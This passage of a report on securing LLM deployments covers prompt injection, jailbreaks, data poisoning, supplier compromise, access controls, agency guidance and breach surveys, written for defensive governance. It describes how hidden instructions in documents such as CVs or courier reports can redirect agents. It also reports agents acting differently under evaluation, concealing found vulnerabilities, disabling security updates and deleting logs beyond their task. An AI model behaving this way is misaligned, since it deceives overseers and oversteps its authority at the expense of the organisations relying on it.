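# Governing the secure and responsible use of large language models

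## How LLMs are used, how they fail and who can govern them

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing. The provider is the company that trains the model and offers access to it. The deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that uses the model in its own services or processes. Many deployers now connect the model to tools, data and memory so that it can carry out tasks as well as write text. Engineers call such a system an agent.

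Once an LLM can open patient files, change code or send payments, somebody has to decide what it may do, who may use it and how to stop attackers from exploiting it. Governing LLMs means making and enforcing those decisions through written rules, technical controls and the security programmes around both.

### How many organisations use them

Survey estimates of the share of firms using AI range from under a fifth to more than two thirds, largely because the surveys ask different people different questions. In the United States, 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, citing a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, reports a share of just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. That count gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size.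 Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was about 37%, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Older American figures are a poor baseline because the Census Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and since November 2025 has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

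In Germany, 37% of firms with ten or more staff use AI, according to federal statistical office figures reported in *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The highest figure comes from *Firm Data on AI*, for which Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. However, the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

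Agents are spreading fastest in big organisations. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year before. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.

DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. About 46% had agents that execute actions within preset rules, and 16% used agents to send automated messages to customers. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. All these surveys cover AI in general,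 including older statistical methods. Generative AI, which includes LLMs, made up 56% of the systems the British firms reported.

Government use is growing from a smaller base. US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. The Department of Veterans Affairs alone lists 367 systems, ranging from clinical tools to benefits processing (Oliverio, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare, benefits and services*, 2026). Agencies must designate some uses "high-impact", which obliges them to test the system, monitor it and offer an appeal to anyone who receives an adverse decision. FedScoop found that agencies vary a great deal in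 what they disclose about these uses. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register of what agencies report about themselves, lists 445 high-impact uses and shows that about seven in ten agencies have stated nothing about each safeguard. A blank field does not prove that the safeguard is missing, but it leaves citizens unable to find out whether it exists.

### One stream of text

When a user sends a message to a deployed LLM, the deployer's software puts its own standing instructions before the message and often adds passages fetched from a document store or the web. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of text. The software can label the parts, and providers train models to give some parts priority, but the labels are also just text in that sequence.

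Older software can keep commands and data apart. A well-built database program marks the text a customer typed, and the database engine never executes that text. LLMs have no such mechanism. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'". A token is the small piece of text that the model predicts. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this with the old telephone network, in which control signals travelled on the same line as voices and a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Telephone engineers fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel, but nobody has yet found an equivalent fix for LLMs.

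Tools turn a model's output into actions. The model only produces text, but some of that text follows an agreed format, such as the name of a function and an amount of money. Ordinary software reads that text and does what it specifies. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, consider this step the main change in the security problem, because a sentence that would only be bad text from a chatbot may delete a file when it comes from an agent.

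### One request through a customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop runs an agent for customer complaints, and a customer reports that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund.

1. The shop's software opens the stream with its instructions (refund up to £50, never discuss other customers) and a list of tools. It adds the customer's message. Outside text has now entered, since nobody at the shop wrote it.
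2. The model produces a request for the order record, and the software runs the search with the agent's login. Permissions matter here for the first time. The login may open this customer's record only, or it may open the whole database.
3. The record joins the stream, with the customer's name, address and purchases. Private data now sits beside text from outside.
4. The software fetches the shop's returns policy and the courier's delivery report. The report is outside text again, this time from a company that is not even part of the conversation.
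5. The model produces an instruction to refund £35. Separate code compares the sum with the limit, then either pays or passes the case to an employee.
6. The customer gets a reply. The software writes a log and may save a note to the agent's memory, from which an error or a planted falsehood can return in a later conversation.

Steps 2 and 5 deserve most of a security team's attention, because step 2 determines how much the agent could disclose and step 5 determines how much it could spend. The shop controls both steps without access to the model's internals.

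### How it goes wrong

In a prompt injection, the model treats text it reads, such as an email, as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks an LLM to score CVs, where a candidate who hides an instruction in their CV may get it approved for interview. At the shop, a line in the courier's report could cause the model to send a refund to the wrong person, and the writer of that line would not need an account. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its powers on behalf of an attacker who lacks them. Researchers measure the danger by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim under stated test conditions.

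A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its provider has trained it to refuse, such as supplying working malware. Natanzi and Tang distinguish the two terms but point out that one attack can be both. In a chatbot without tools, a jailbreak only produces forbidden text, but in an agent it can also cause the model to read or send data or execute code.

Data leakage means that private information reaches someone who has no right to it. The shop's agent might give one customer another's address because its login opens every record. Leaks can also come from logs, memory or the training data, which models sometimes reproduce word for word. Natanzi and Tang stress that fixing one of these sources does not fix the others. A model that has memorised no secrets will still disclose them if the search tool fetches files that the user is not allowed to see.

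Attackers poison data when they alter what a model learns from or looks up. A false returns policy in the shop's document store would mislead every customer who asked about returns. Poison in training data is harder to find, because the model may pass all the usual tests and misbehave only when a specific trigger appears. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower route, in which hostile feedback from the live system can enter the data for the next round of training.

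A compromised supplier can do damage through a component that the deployer trusted. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by six cyber agencies, describes one such scenario. The owner of a customer-support agent adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, and an attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on permission checks made at start-up, and the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

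An authorised user can misuse a model without breaking in. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee asks an agent that installs software updates to clear the firewall logs as well. The agent does so because its permissions allow the deletion no matter who asks. A stranger who uses a valid account at the provider to write thousands of fraudulent emails is also misusing authorised access. Batzolis and colleagues class such people separately from outside attackers because they already hold credentials, so a guarded perimeter does not stop them and defence depends on filters and limits on permissions.

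LLMs can cause harm without an attacker. They produce false statements that sound right. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent with the goal of keeping a server running might switch off security updates to avoid a restart.

### Two meanings of access control

Public debate about "access" often confuses model access with system permissions. Model access covers who may use a given model and which capabilities are enabled for them. The provider mostly controls this through accounts, identity checks and a published usage policy that states which uses are permitted and forbidden. System permissions determine which data and tools a deployed LLM may use and which actions it may take. The deployer sets these, and the usual standard is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions needed for its current task. A calendar assistant that serves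 one person but can read everyone's meetings violates this standard.

The two controls stop different people. If a provider checks the identity of every customer, the shop will pass the check, but its agent will still be exposed to whatever the courier's report contains. Cutting that agent's permissions to the minimum does not affect a criminal who uses the same model from home to write fraudulent emails. A proposal to "restrict access to AI in hospitals" could mean either control, and evidence that one works does not show that the other does.

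The difference between controlling who has a model and controlling what it can access is clearest with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The provider cannot take the model back from anyone who has it, but a hospital that runs it on its own machines can still decide which records it can access.

### Who can see and change what

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
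|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training data, test results, and use of the models it hosts | The model's behaviour, the usage policy, who gets which capabilities |
| Deployer | Its own data, the agent's permissions and logs; little of how the model came about | Instructions, tools, permissions, human approvals, choice of supplier |
| User | The conversation and its result | What to ask, what data to enter, whether to act on the answer |
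| State | What the law obliges others to record and disclose, and its own systems | Legal duties, penalties, conditions on public purchases |

No party sees the whole path, and deployers often know very little about the supplier's side. In the British finance survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important. Only 24% of firms said they knew such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on the same survey. These are banks and insurers under close supervision, so a small shop or a school is unlikely to know more. Deployers also lose track of their own staff's AI use when employees turn to tools the organisation has not authorised. Nobody has set permissions for this use, and the security team receives no logs of it.

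Regulators, too, see least at the stages when developers make the most consequential choices about an LLM. Batzolis and colleagues divided the life of an LLM into 32 stages and matched them to the provisions of the EU's AI Act, an American risk framework and an international management standard. The provisions that produce evidence, such as logging and reporting duties, cluster where a finished system goes into use. Choices about training data and what the model should be able to do come much earlier. This is an analysis of documents, and a regulator with strong inspection powers might see more than the texts suggest.

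### Five views and four questions

People who work on these problems hold five broad views of what to do.

- Run LLM security inside the existing security programme, because an LLM system is an IT system and the organisation already has people and procedures for those.
- Treat the model as untrusted and limit what it can reach, so that a hostile instruction does little harm even when it works.
- Give the strongest capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked, an arrangement known as verified access.
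- Keep access broad and act against misuse, since most users are honest and defenders need good tools as much as attackers do.
- Set binding rules in public law, because companies should not write the terms on which they put everyone else at risk.

They disagree on four questions. The first is whether a model can be made to ignore hostile instructions. If it can, tight limits on every agent prevent a lot of useful work for little gain. The second is whether restricting access keeps dangerous capabilities from attackers, or whether attackers get them elsewhere while honest users wait for approval. The third is which critical tasks may be given to an LLM, when a failure could endanger life, essential services, legal rights or large sums of money. The fourth is whether the provider, the deployer or a legislature decides who may use a model and for what.

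These views can be combined, and most organisations do so. Of the British finance firms that answered in full, 94% have firm-wide AI policies or standards, nearly all withhold broad autonomy from their agents, and all are regulated. Only verified access and broad access conflict, and even then a provider can open most of a model to everyone and check identities only for the few capabilities it considers most dangerous.

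## First view: run LLM security inside the existing security programme

Most hospitals, banks and public offices that adopt an LLM already have a security programme. They keep a list of their computers, approve new software, control who may open which file, and have a team that responds when something breaks. The first view is that this programme should cover LLMs like any other software, with additions where LLMs behave differently.

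The main statement of this view is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with two American agencies and one each from Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It came out in May 2026 and is mostly about AI agents.

### Why the agencies reject a separate discipline

The agencies start from the fact that an AI system is an IT system. It runs on software and hardware, communicates over networks and exchanges data with other services, so it faces many of the same threats as other IT systems. An attacker who steals the credentials of the online shop's refund agent can issue refunds without tricking the model.

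They also argue that the boundary between AI risks and other risks is disappearing as organisations build AI into more of their processes. For example, a hostile email might cause an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware. The mail filter, the agent's permissions and the laptop's antivirus software could each stop this, but a separate AI security team would probably manage only the permissions.

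Keeping AI inside the security programme lets an organisation reuse methods that have worked elsewhere. The agencies name secure by design (building protection in from the start), defence in depth (overlapping protections, so that one failure does not expose the whole system), identity management, continuous monitoring and incident response. They consider these methods especially important for agents, because an autonomous agent can make an ordinary mistake worse. For example, an agent may use an unneeded permission on its first day, when a clerk might have left it unused for years.

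The agencies accept much of the argument that AI is different. They write that security tools for AI agents have gaps, that the relevant standards are immature and that rules designed for people do not always work for agents. So they expect new work, but they want it done within the frameworks that security staff already use.

### The five classes of risk

The agencies sort what can go wrong with agents into five classes.

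- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more permissions than its task needs, or when an attacker steals an agent's credentials and acts in its name. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits a procurement agent's power to approve payments.
- Design and configuration risks come from decisions that engineers make before launch, such as the start-up permission checks that the attacker exploited in the scheduling-component scenario.
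- Behaviour risks cover agents that take harmful shortcuts, misread what people want or mislead them. The agencies note that some agents act differently under evaluation, and that an agent may conceal a vulnerability it has found instead of reporting it.
- Structural risks arise from the connections among agents and tools. In the agencies' scenario, agents keep handing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some then produce false results that others accept, and one picks a malicious tool that exposes private documents.
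- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why something happened. Several agents might jointly approve a wrong payment, each handling only part of the task and leaving only part of the record.

The first view is strongest on excess permissions and careless configuration, which security teams have dealt with for decades. It is weaker on misleading behaviour, because no ordinary patch fixes a program that behaves well in testing and badly afterwards. The agencies' own remedies include adversarial training and checking whether an agent's actions match its stated intentions, work that few IT departments have ever had to do.

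### What should be in place before the first agent

The agencies list in an appendix what an organisation should have before it introduces agents. They ask for a design with strong authentication, encryption, limits on request rates and an isolated environment. Permissions should cover only the resources, operations and times a role needs. Credentials should expire when a job ends, and extra rights for a sub-task should end with it. Components should verify that nobody has altered or replayed the messages they receive. The design should also let staff see enough to detect signs of deception.

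For development, the agencies ask for a recognised secure software development method, checks on outside code, threat modelling (working out in advance who might attack and how) and an incident response plan that the team regularly tests. Owners should include only components they fully understand and whose risks they accept.

Apart from the point about deception, a security manager could have received much the same list ten years ago. That supports the agencies' argument, since an organisation without these things is unready for agents for reasons that have little to do with AI. The rule about components, though, is much harder to satisfy with an LLM. Nobody fully understands how a large model arrives at its output, so the rule, taken literally, would exclude nearly every LLM on the market. An owner can still understand which data and tools the model can reach.

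### Inventory, owner and data

The programme starts with an inventory, because nobody can protect a system they do not know about. For LLMs, the inventory needs to cover not only machines and software but also the model and its version, every agent, and the tools and data each agent can reach. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a registry that both records and controls access. Software would refuse any agent or cryptographic key not in the registry, and staff would regularly compare the entries with the agents actually running. Some agents can create others to handle parts of a task, so the list may be out of date within hours.

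Agents also log in with their own credentials, which many organisations control poorly. The latest annual survey sponsored by IBM (2026) covers 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Only 46% reported securing machine credentials in their AI workflows, according to *Policy Without Control* (2026), an analysis of the survey by the trade publication ComplexDiscovery.

Staff use of unauthorised AI tools, known as shadow AI, is the hardest use to inventory. The telecoms company Verizon classed 45% of employees as regular AI users on their work devices in its 2026 breach report, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). The share was 15% a year earlier, according to *Top 5 Data-Layer Takeaways in the Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), a brief from the security vendor Kiteworks. Verizon also found that 67% of users reached AI services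 through non-company accounts. ComplexDiscovery recommends looking for shadow AI in network traffic, browser data, single sign-on logs and expense claims for AI subscriptions.

Each system then needs a named owner. In older software, the owner can often trace a mistake to a setting or a line of code, but when several agents work on a task, the mistake may not come from any one of them. The agencies therefore want a written policy that sets out in advance who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. They also want designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions need human approval. At the shop, the obvious owner is the head of customer service, who can change the £50 refund limit and will receive the complaints if the agent pays the wrong people.

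Data classification means labelling information by the damage its disclosure would do and setting handling rules for each label. An LLM complicates this because a single answer can combine a public returns policy with a private order record, and then needs the stricter of the two labels. LLM systems also create new copies of information. To search documents by meaning, software converts passages into lists of numbers called embeddings and stores them, often alongside the original text. ComplexDiscovery points out that retention schedules often omit these stores and saved prompts. The agencies add that agent systems tend to hold user requests, company documents and the keys to other services together, which makes them an attractive target.

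### Internal acceptable-use rules

An organisation's internal acceptable-use rules bind its staff and are separate from the usage policy a provider sets for its customers. The internal rules should specify which tools and accounts employees should use, which data may go into each, which results a person must check before anyone relies on them, and whom to tell after a mistake.

Older rules could approve a program for a purpose, since a payroll program, for example, handles only payroll. An LLM accepts any text, so the rules have to cover data and tasks as well as products. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that employees submitted company source code to outside generative AI models more often than any other type of data. They were probably trying to get their work done, since Verizon counts unapproved AI use among non-malicious insider actions. Unapproved AI use now ranks third among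 those actions, with a share four times that of the previous year.

A complete ban would therefore be risky, because some of this use would probably move to private phones, where the security team can't see it. An approved tool under a company account at least produces logs and comes with terms the organisation has negotiated. Staff also need to know that the tool exists and what they may put into it. In IBM's sample, 30% of organisations trained employees on AI risks, compared with 36% in the previous year's sample.

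Agents need their own rules. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend explicit lists of forbidden actions, with software limits that the agent cannot override. The shop can tell its agent never to discuss other customers, but that rule is much more reliable when the agent's login cannot open those customers' records.

### Supplier review

A supplier review covers what access a product needs, what the supplier does with the customer's data and how quickly it fixes faults. LLM systems add suppliers that a purchasing department may never hear of, because a developer can connect an agent to an outside tool without buying anything. The text descriptions that come with tools also influence which ones the model chooses, and the agencies warn that agents choose persuasively described tools more often. They also warn that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to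 those of legitimate ones. The agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions and a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a product.

Even legitimate connecting software can be insecure. The security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI assistants with other systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that developers had released fixes for the five flaws the firm identified publicly. Many of the others, which the firm had disclosed privately, still had no fix in late November. The firm ran controlled experiments and did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

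In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools to government and business, told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral. According to the company's account in Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026), the agents got in after less than twelve hours through flaws in administration and sales software from outside suppliers. It says they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Cathedral called this a wake-up call for every company in the United States.

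Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described the affected systems as a "limited set". It also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). A spokesperson said that monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that the company shut off access the same day and that it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

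凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Anthropic said the researchers had reached some business contact details and basic account records, but not customer conversations with its models, AI system code or model weights (the trained parameters). It disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a repair. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, not fully following its rules for outsiders invited to look for flaws, and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

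Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for *The Washington Post* and thought the researchers had found significant problems. In his view, every company struggles with the outside applications it connects to its systems, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Both companies had reasons to tell the story as they did, and we have only Anthropic's word for much of what Cathedral did not reach. Still, neither company described an attack that tricked one of Anthropic's models. The agents went through ordinary business software, which a supplier review should cover, and monitoring helped limit the damage after the review missed something. An AI security team that examined only Anthropic's models would have missed the route the agents took.

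### Testing and logging

Testers check older software by giving it fixed inputs and confirming that it produces the right outputs. An LLM can respond differently to the same input, so a single successful test shows little. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend collecting several responses to each prompt and testing with different tools, different levels of autonomy, and with and without other agents. They also recommend red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. Testing has to continue after release, because a new model version or an extra tool changes the system. The agencies want deployers to start with low-risk tasks and widen an agent's access only as the results justify it.

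The agencies acknowledge that small changes of wording can alter a test's result and that test conditions only partly resemble real use. They warn that such gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Failing a pre-release test can therefore be a reason to hold an agent back, but passing one is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

An investigator may not be able to reproduce an agent's mistake by running the same request again, so the log of the first run may be the only evidence. The agencies want logs to include prompts, tool calls, retrieved information, and changes to memory and permissions. Such logs are long and repetitive. They can also contain the same private data as the system, so they need a classification label too. Agents should not have write access to the logs, and deleting a log should require a person's approval.

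### Incident response and retirement

A patch from the supplier usually fixes a conventional flaw, but there may be nothing to patch when an agent has followed a hostile instruction. The response team then has to contain the agent, which it can do by withdrawing the agent's credentials, disconnecting its tools and restoring an earlier version that worked properly. Agents act faster than people can watch them, so the agencies recommend software that automatically cuts an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. The team must also check what the agent wrote to memory, because the same false information may cause another incident if it is still stored there.

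Existing programmes are generally slow to deal with breaches. ComplexDiscovery reports that the organisations in IBM's sample took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, across breaches of every kind, up from 241 in the previous edition. An agent with permission to send payments could do a great deal of damage in far less time.

The agencies organise their advice into design, development, deployment and operation, with no separate stage for retirement. Their rule that credentials should expire helps, because an agent without valid credentials can do little. The owner still has to remove the agent from the registry, disconnect its tools, and delete or archive its prompts, logs and embeddings. ComplexDiscovery warns that embeddings and saved prompts can remain after the records they came from are gone. A hospital might delete a patient's file on schedule and still hold its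 contents in a search index. Providers also withdraw old models on their own timetable, and the deployer then has to test the replacement much as it would a new system.

### How two frameworks arrange the steps

The current version of the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is 2.0. It sorts security work into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST's draft guide to AI, the Cyber AI Profile, keeps that structure and describes what AI changes within it. NIST is also preparing overlays, which adjust its existing catalogue of security controls for AI systems. Both projects adapt documents that security teams already use.

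*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into three focus areas. Secure covers protecting the AI systems an organisation uses. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a power grid that uses AI to balance its loads. Defend covers defenders' use of AI, and Thwart covers protection against attackers who use it. The steps described above belong mainly under Secure. Cathedral's intrusion belongs under Thwart, and an organisation could face a similar attack even if it runs no LLMs.

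The Profile is unfinished. NIST issued the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to release an initial public draft during 2026, but in mid-November the status on the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, was still "Reviewing Comments". The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the draft has "AI". Participants at a January workshop raised the Profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms and usable examples (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). A security team can use the draft as a checklist today, but the details will probably change.

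ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and regular reviews an organisation uses to direct its AI work. It has the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security, so a company that already follows one can add the other without starting again. ISO/IEC 42001 covers effects on individuals and society as well as security. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. The table shows the closest match for each step in the two frameworks.

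| Step | Function in Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Control area in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Identify | Resources for AI systems |
| Named owner | Govern | Internal organisation |
| Data classification | Identify | Data for AI systems |
| Acceptable-use rules | Govern | AI policies; use of AI systems |
| Supplier review | Govern | Third-party and customer relationships |
| Testing before release | Protect | AI system life cycle |
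| Logging | Protect, Detect | AI system life cycle |
| Incident response | Respond, Recover | Information for interested parties |
| Retirement | Identify | AI system life cycle |

### What the breach surveys show

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) is based on a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which conducted 3,558 interviews about breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. About 21% of the organisations surveyed reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% in the previous edition (IBM, 2025). Of the organisations with such an incident, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, down from 97%. Across the whole sample, 40% applied access controls to AI models and data.

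If both questions about access controls measured the same thing, these numbers imply that roughly 4% of the organisations with controls had an AI incident, against roughly 32% of those without. The gap is large, but it is only a correlation. Organisations that control access to their AI systems probably do other things well too. People who have just suffered an AI breach are also likely to judge that their controls were not "proper", even if they thought otherwise before.

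The causes of incidents fit the first view fairly well. IBM found that the two most common were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins, and misconfigured cloud services, at 27% each. Incident rates were similar for open-source and vendor-supplied AI, which suggests that how an organisation runs a system matters more than where it came from. The costs fit less well, because a programme that handled only the familiar faults would prevent many incidents but could still miss the most expensive ones. The two most expensive types were model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, at an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million.

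IBM's figure for unapproved use rose from 20% to 43%, but it is unclear what the percentage measures. ComplexDiscovery treats it as a share of the organisations in the sample, while Cybersecurity Dive describes it as a share of security incidents. Breaches that involved unapproved use cost an average of $5.39 million, against $4.99 million for all breaches, but the survey does not show that the unapproved tools caused the difference.

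ComplexDiscovery gives several reasons to treat all these figures with caution. Ponemon did not draw a random sample, and it says the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. The answers are self-reported and the costs are estimates. Each year's sample contains different organisations, so a change between years does not show that any particular company improved or got worse. IBM also sells the kinds of identity and security products that look good in the results.

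Verizon's report covers a much larger set of cases, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and 31,000 security incidents from 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026). Third parties played a part in 48% of the breaches, as Kiteworks reports, and 31% began with attackers exploiting a software vulnerability. Vulnerabilities were a more common way in than stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. These figures cover breaches in general, so they support reviewing suppliers and patching software quickly, but they don't show anything specific to LLMs. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) adds that the data come from 2025, before the latest advances in frontier models.

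Neither survey's headline figures show whether certification under ISO/IEC 42001 reduces incidents. To find out, researchers would have to follow certified organisations and similar uncertified ones over the same period. Every organisation in IBM's sample had suffered a breach, so the sample cannot show what prevents one. Careful firms are also more likely to seek certification, so a lower incident rate among certified firms could reflect their earlier good habits rather than the certificate. An auditor's certificate establishes that a management system exists and covers a stated part of the organisation, but not that a particular agent can withstand an attack.

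### Does paperwork replace protection?

Critics of this approach worry that an organisation will write a policy, fill in a register and obtain a certificate, but leave its agent's login with the same permissions as before. The IBM figures give them some support. In the 2026 sample, 33% of organisations had an AI policy still in development, up from 22% the year before, while the share with a finished policy fell from 37% to 32%. Strict approval processes for AI deployments fell from 45% to 38%, and regular audits for unapproved use from 34% to 29%. Adversarial testing was the only one of six comparable controls to become more common, rising from 22% to 25%. ComplexDiscovery describes the result as policy that appears in presentations without being implemented as a control.

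However, about two thirds of these organisations had no finished AI policy, so too much paperwork is unlikely to be their main problem. Many of the agencies' recommendations also lead to controls that software enforces, such as denying access to unregistered agents, expiring credentials and holding requests to delete logs until they are approved. A manager can test any written rule by asking what would happen if somebody broke it. A rule against pasting customer records into a private chatbot account offers little protection if nothing would stop an employee from doing so and nobody would notice afterwards. Some documents are useful without software to enforce them, such as a register that names an owner with the authority to switch off an agent at any hour.

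A harder problem for this view is that the existing programme may be bad. In IBM's sample, 53% of organisations had not encrypted sensitive data both in storage and in transit when they were breached. An LLM added to such a programme gets the same poor protection as everything else. But a separate AI security team would have to work with the same unencrypted files, so this is more a reason to repair the programme than to build a second one. Many small organisations, however, have no programme to extend and depend on whatever settings the provider chose.

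Even a good security programme has a gap, because ordinary controls rely on approved software with a valid login to do what its owner intended. The shop's agent can be in the registry, with a named owner, a reviewed supplier and complete logs, and still follow an instruction hidden in a courier's report to issue a refund. The agent's valid login gives the payment system no grounds to refuse. The shop's loss then depends on what the agent's permissions allow.

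## Second view: treat the model as untrusted and limit what it can reach

People who hold the second view assume that somebody will eventually trick the model, so they design the rest of the system to limit the damage. The online shop cannot guarantee that a courier's report contains no hidden instruction, so it can make sure that the agent reading the report is able to pay only the customer who placed the order.

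### Why the NCSC expects no complete fix

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its argument for this view in December 2025. In it, David C says that many security professionals mistake prompt injection for a new version of SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases, and in SQL injection an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, such as the one for an address. SQL injection can be prevented because databases, unlike LLMs, can keep commands and data apart.

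Defences against prompt injection can only approximate that separation. David C lists three that can make attacks harder: detecting hostile text, training the model to prioritise its instructions, and marking which passages are data. He warns against lists of banned phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and against any product whose seller promises to stop prompt injection altogether.

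David C prefers to regard an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who authorized each request. An LLM cannot do this reliably, because any evidence about who is asking reaches it as more text, which the attacker may have written. He concludes that a deployer should plan as if an attacker could call the LLM's tools directly. The main protection then has to come from deterministic code, which applies the same rule however persuasive the text was. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit an LLM.

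This reasoning holds even if filters work quite well. A filter that caught 99% of hostile emails would still miss about ten in a thousand, and sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing. An agent without permission to change bank details cannot change them, however many hostile emails get through. The forecast behind the argument is less certain, since David C writes only that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. How much inconvenience the limits are worth also partly depends on measured attack success rates.

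He also points out that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites, and that it took a decade of leaks to bring about safer defaults. He fears that organisations are now building LLMs into their applications in the same way.

On 20 August 2026, the NCSC turned the December argument into practical advice, after several incidents in which AI models had done things nobody sanctioned. The advice extends the argument to agents that go wrong without an attacker. It is interim and formal guidance will replace it (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

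Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. They should not rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. Nor should they rely only on prompts, partly because an important rule may be lost when software compresses the record of a long task. Every agent should run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that controls what the agent can connect to. Where possible, the sandbox should refuse network connections by default. The NCSC grades network restrictions in four levels. The least strict allows unrestricted access, and the strictest uses a locally hosted model with no outside connection.

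The NCSC counts every key and logged-in session available to an agent as part of its "blast radius", meaning the damage it could do if it malfunctioned or an attacker took it over. Turner describes shrinking this by having a separate program add the credential to a request after the agent has sent it, so the agent never holds a key it could leak. The organisation also needs a way to halt the agent at once, which may mean cutting its network access and its link to the model as well as stopping its program.

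### How a minor tool came to approve payments

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies illustrate the confused deputy with an organisation that lets a procurement agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contract files. It reviews these permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust whatever it does.

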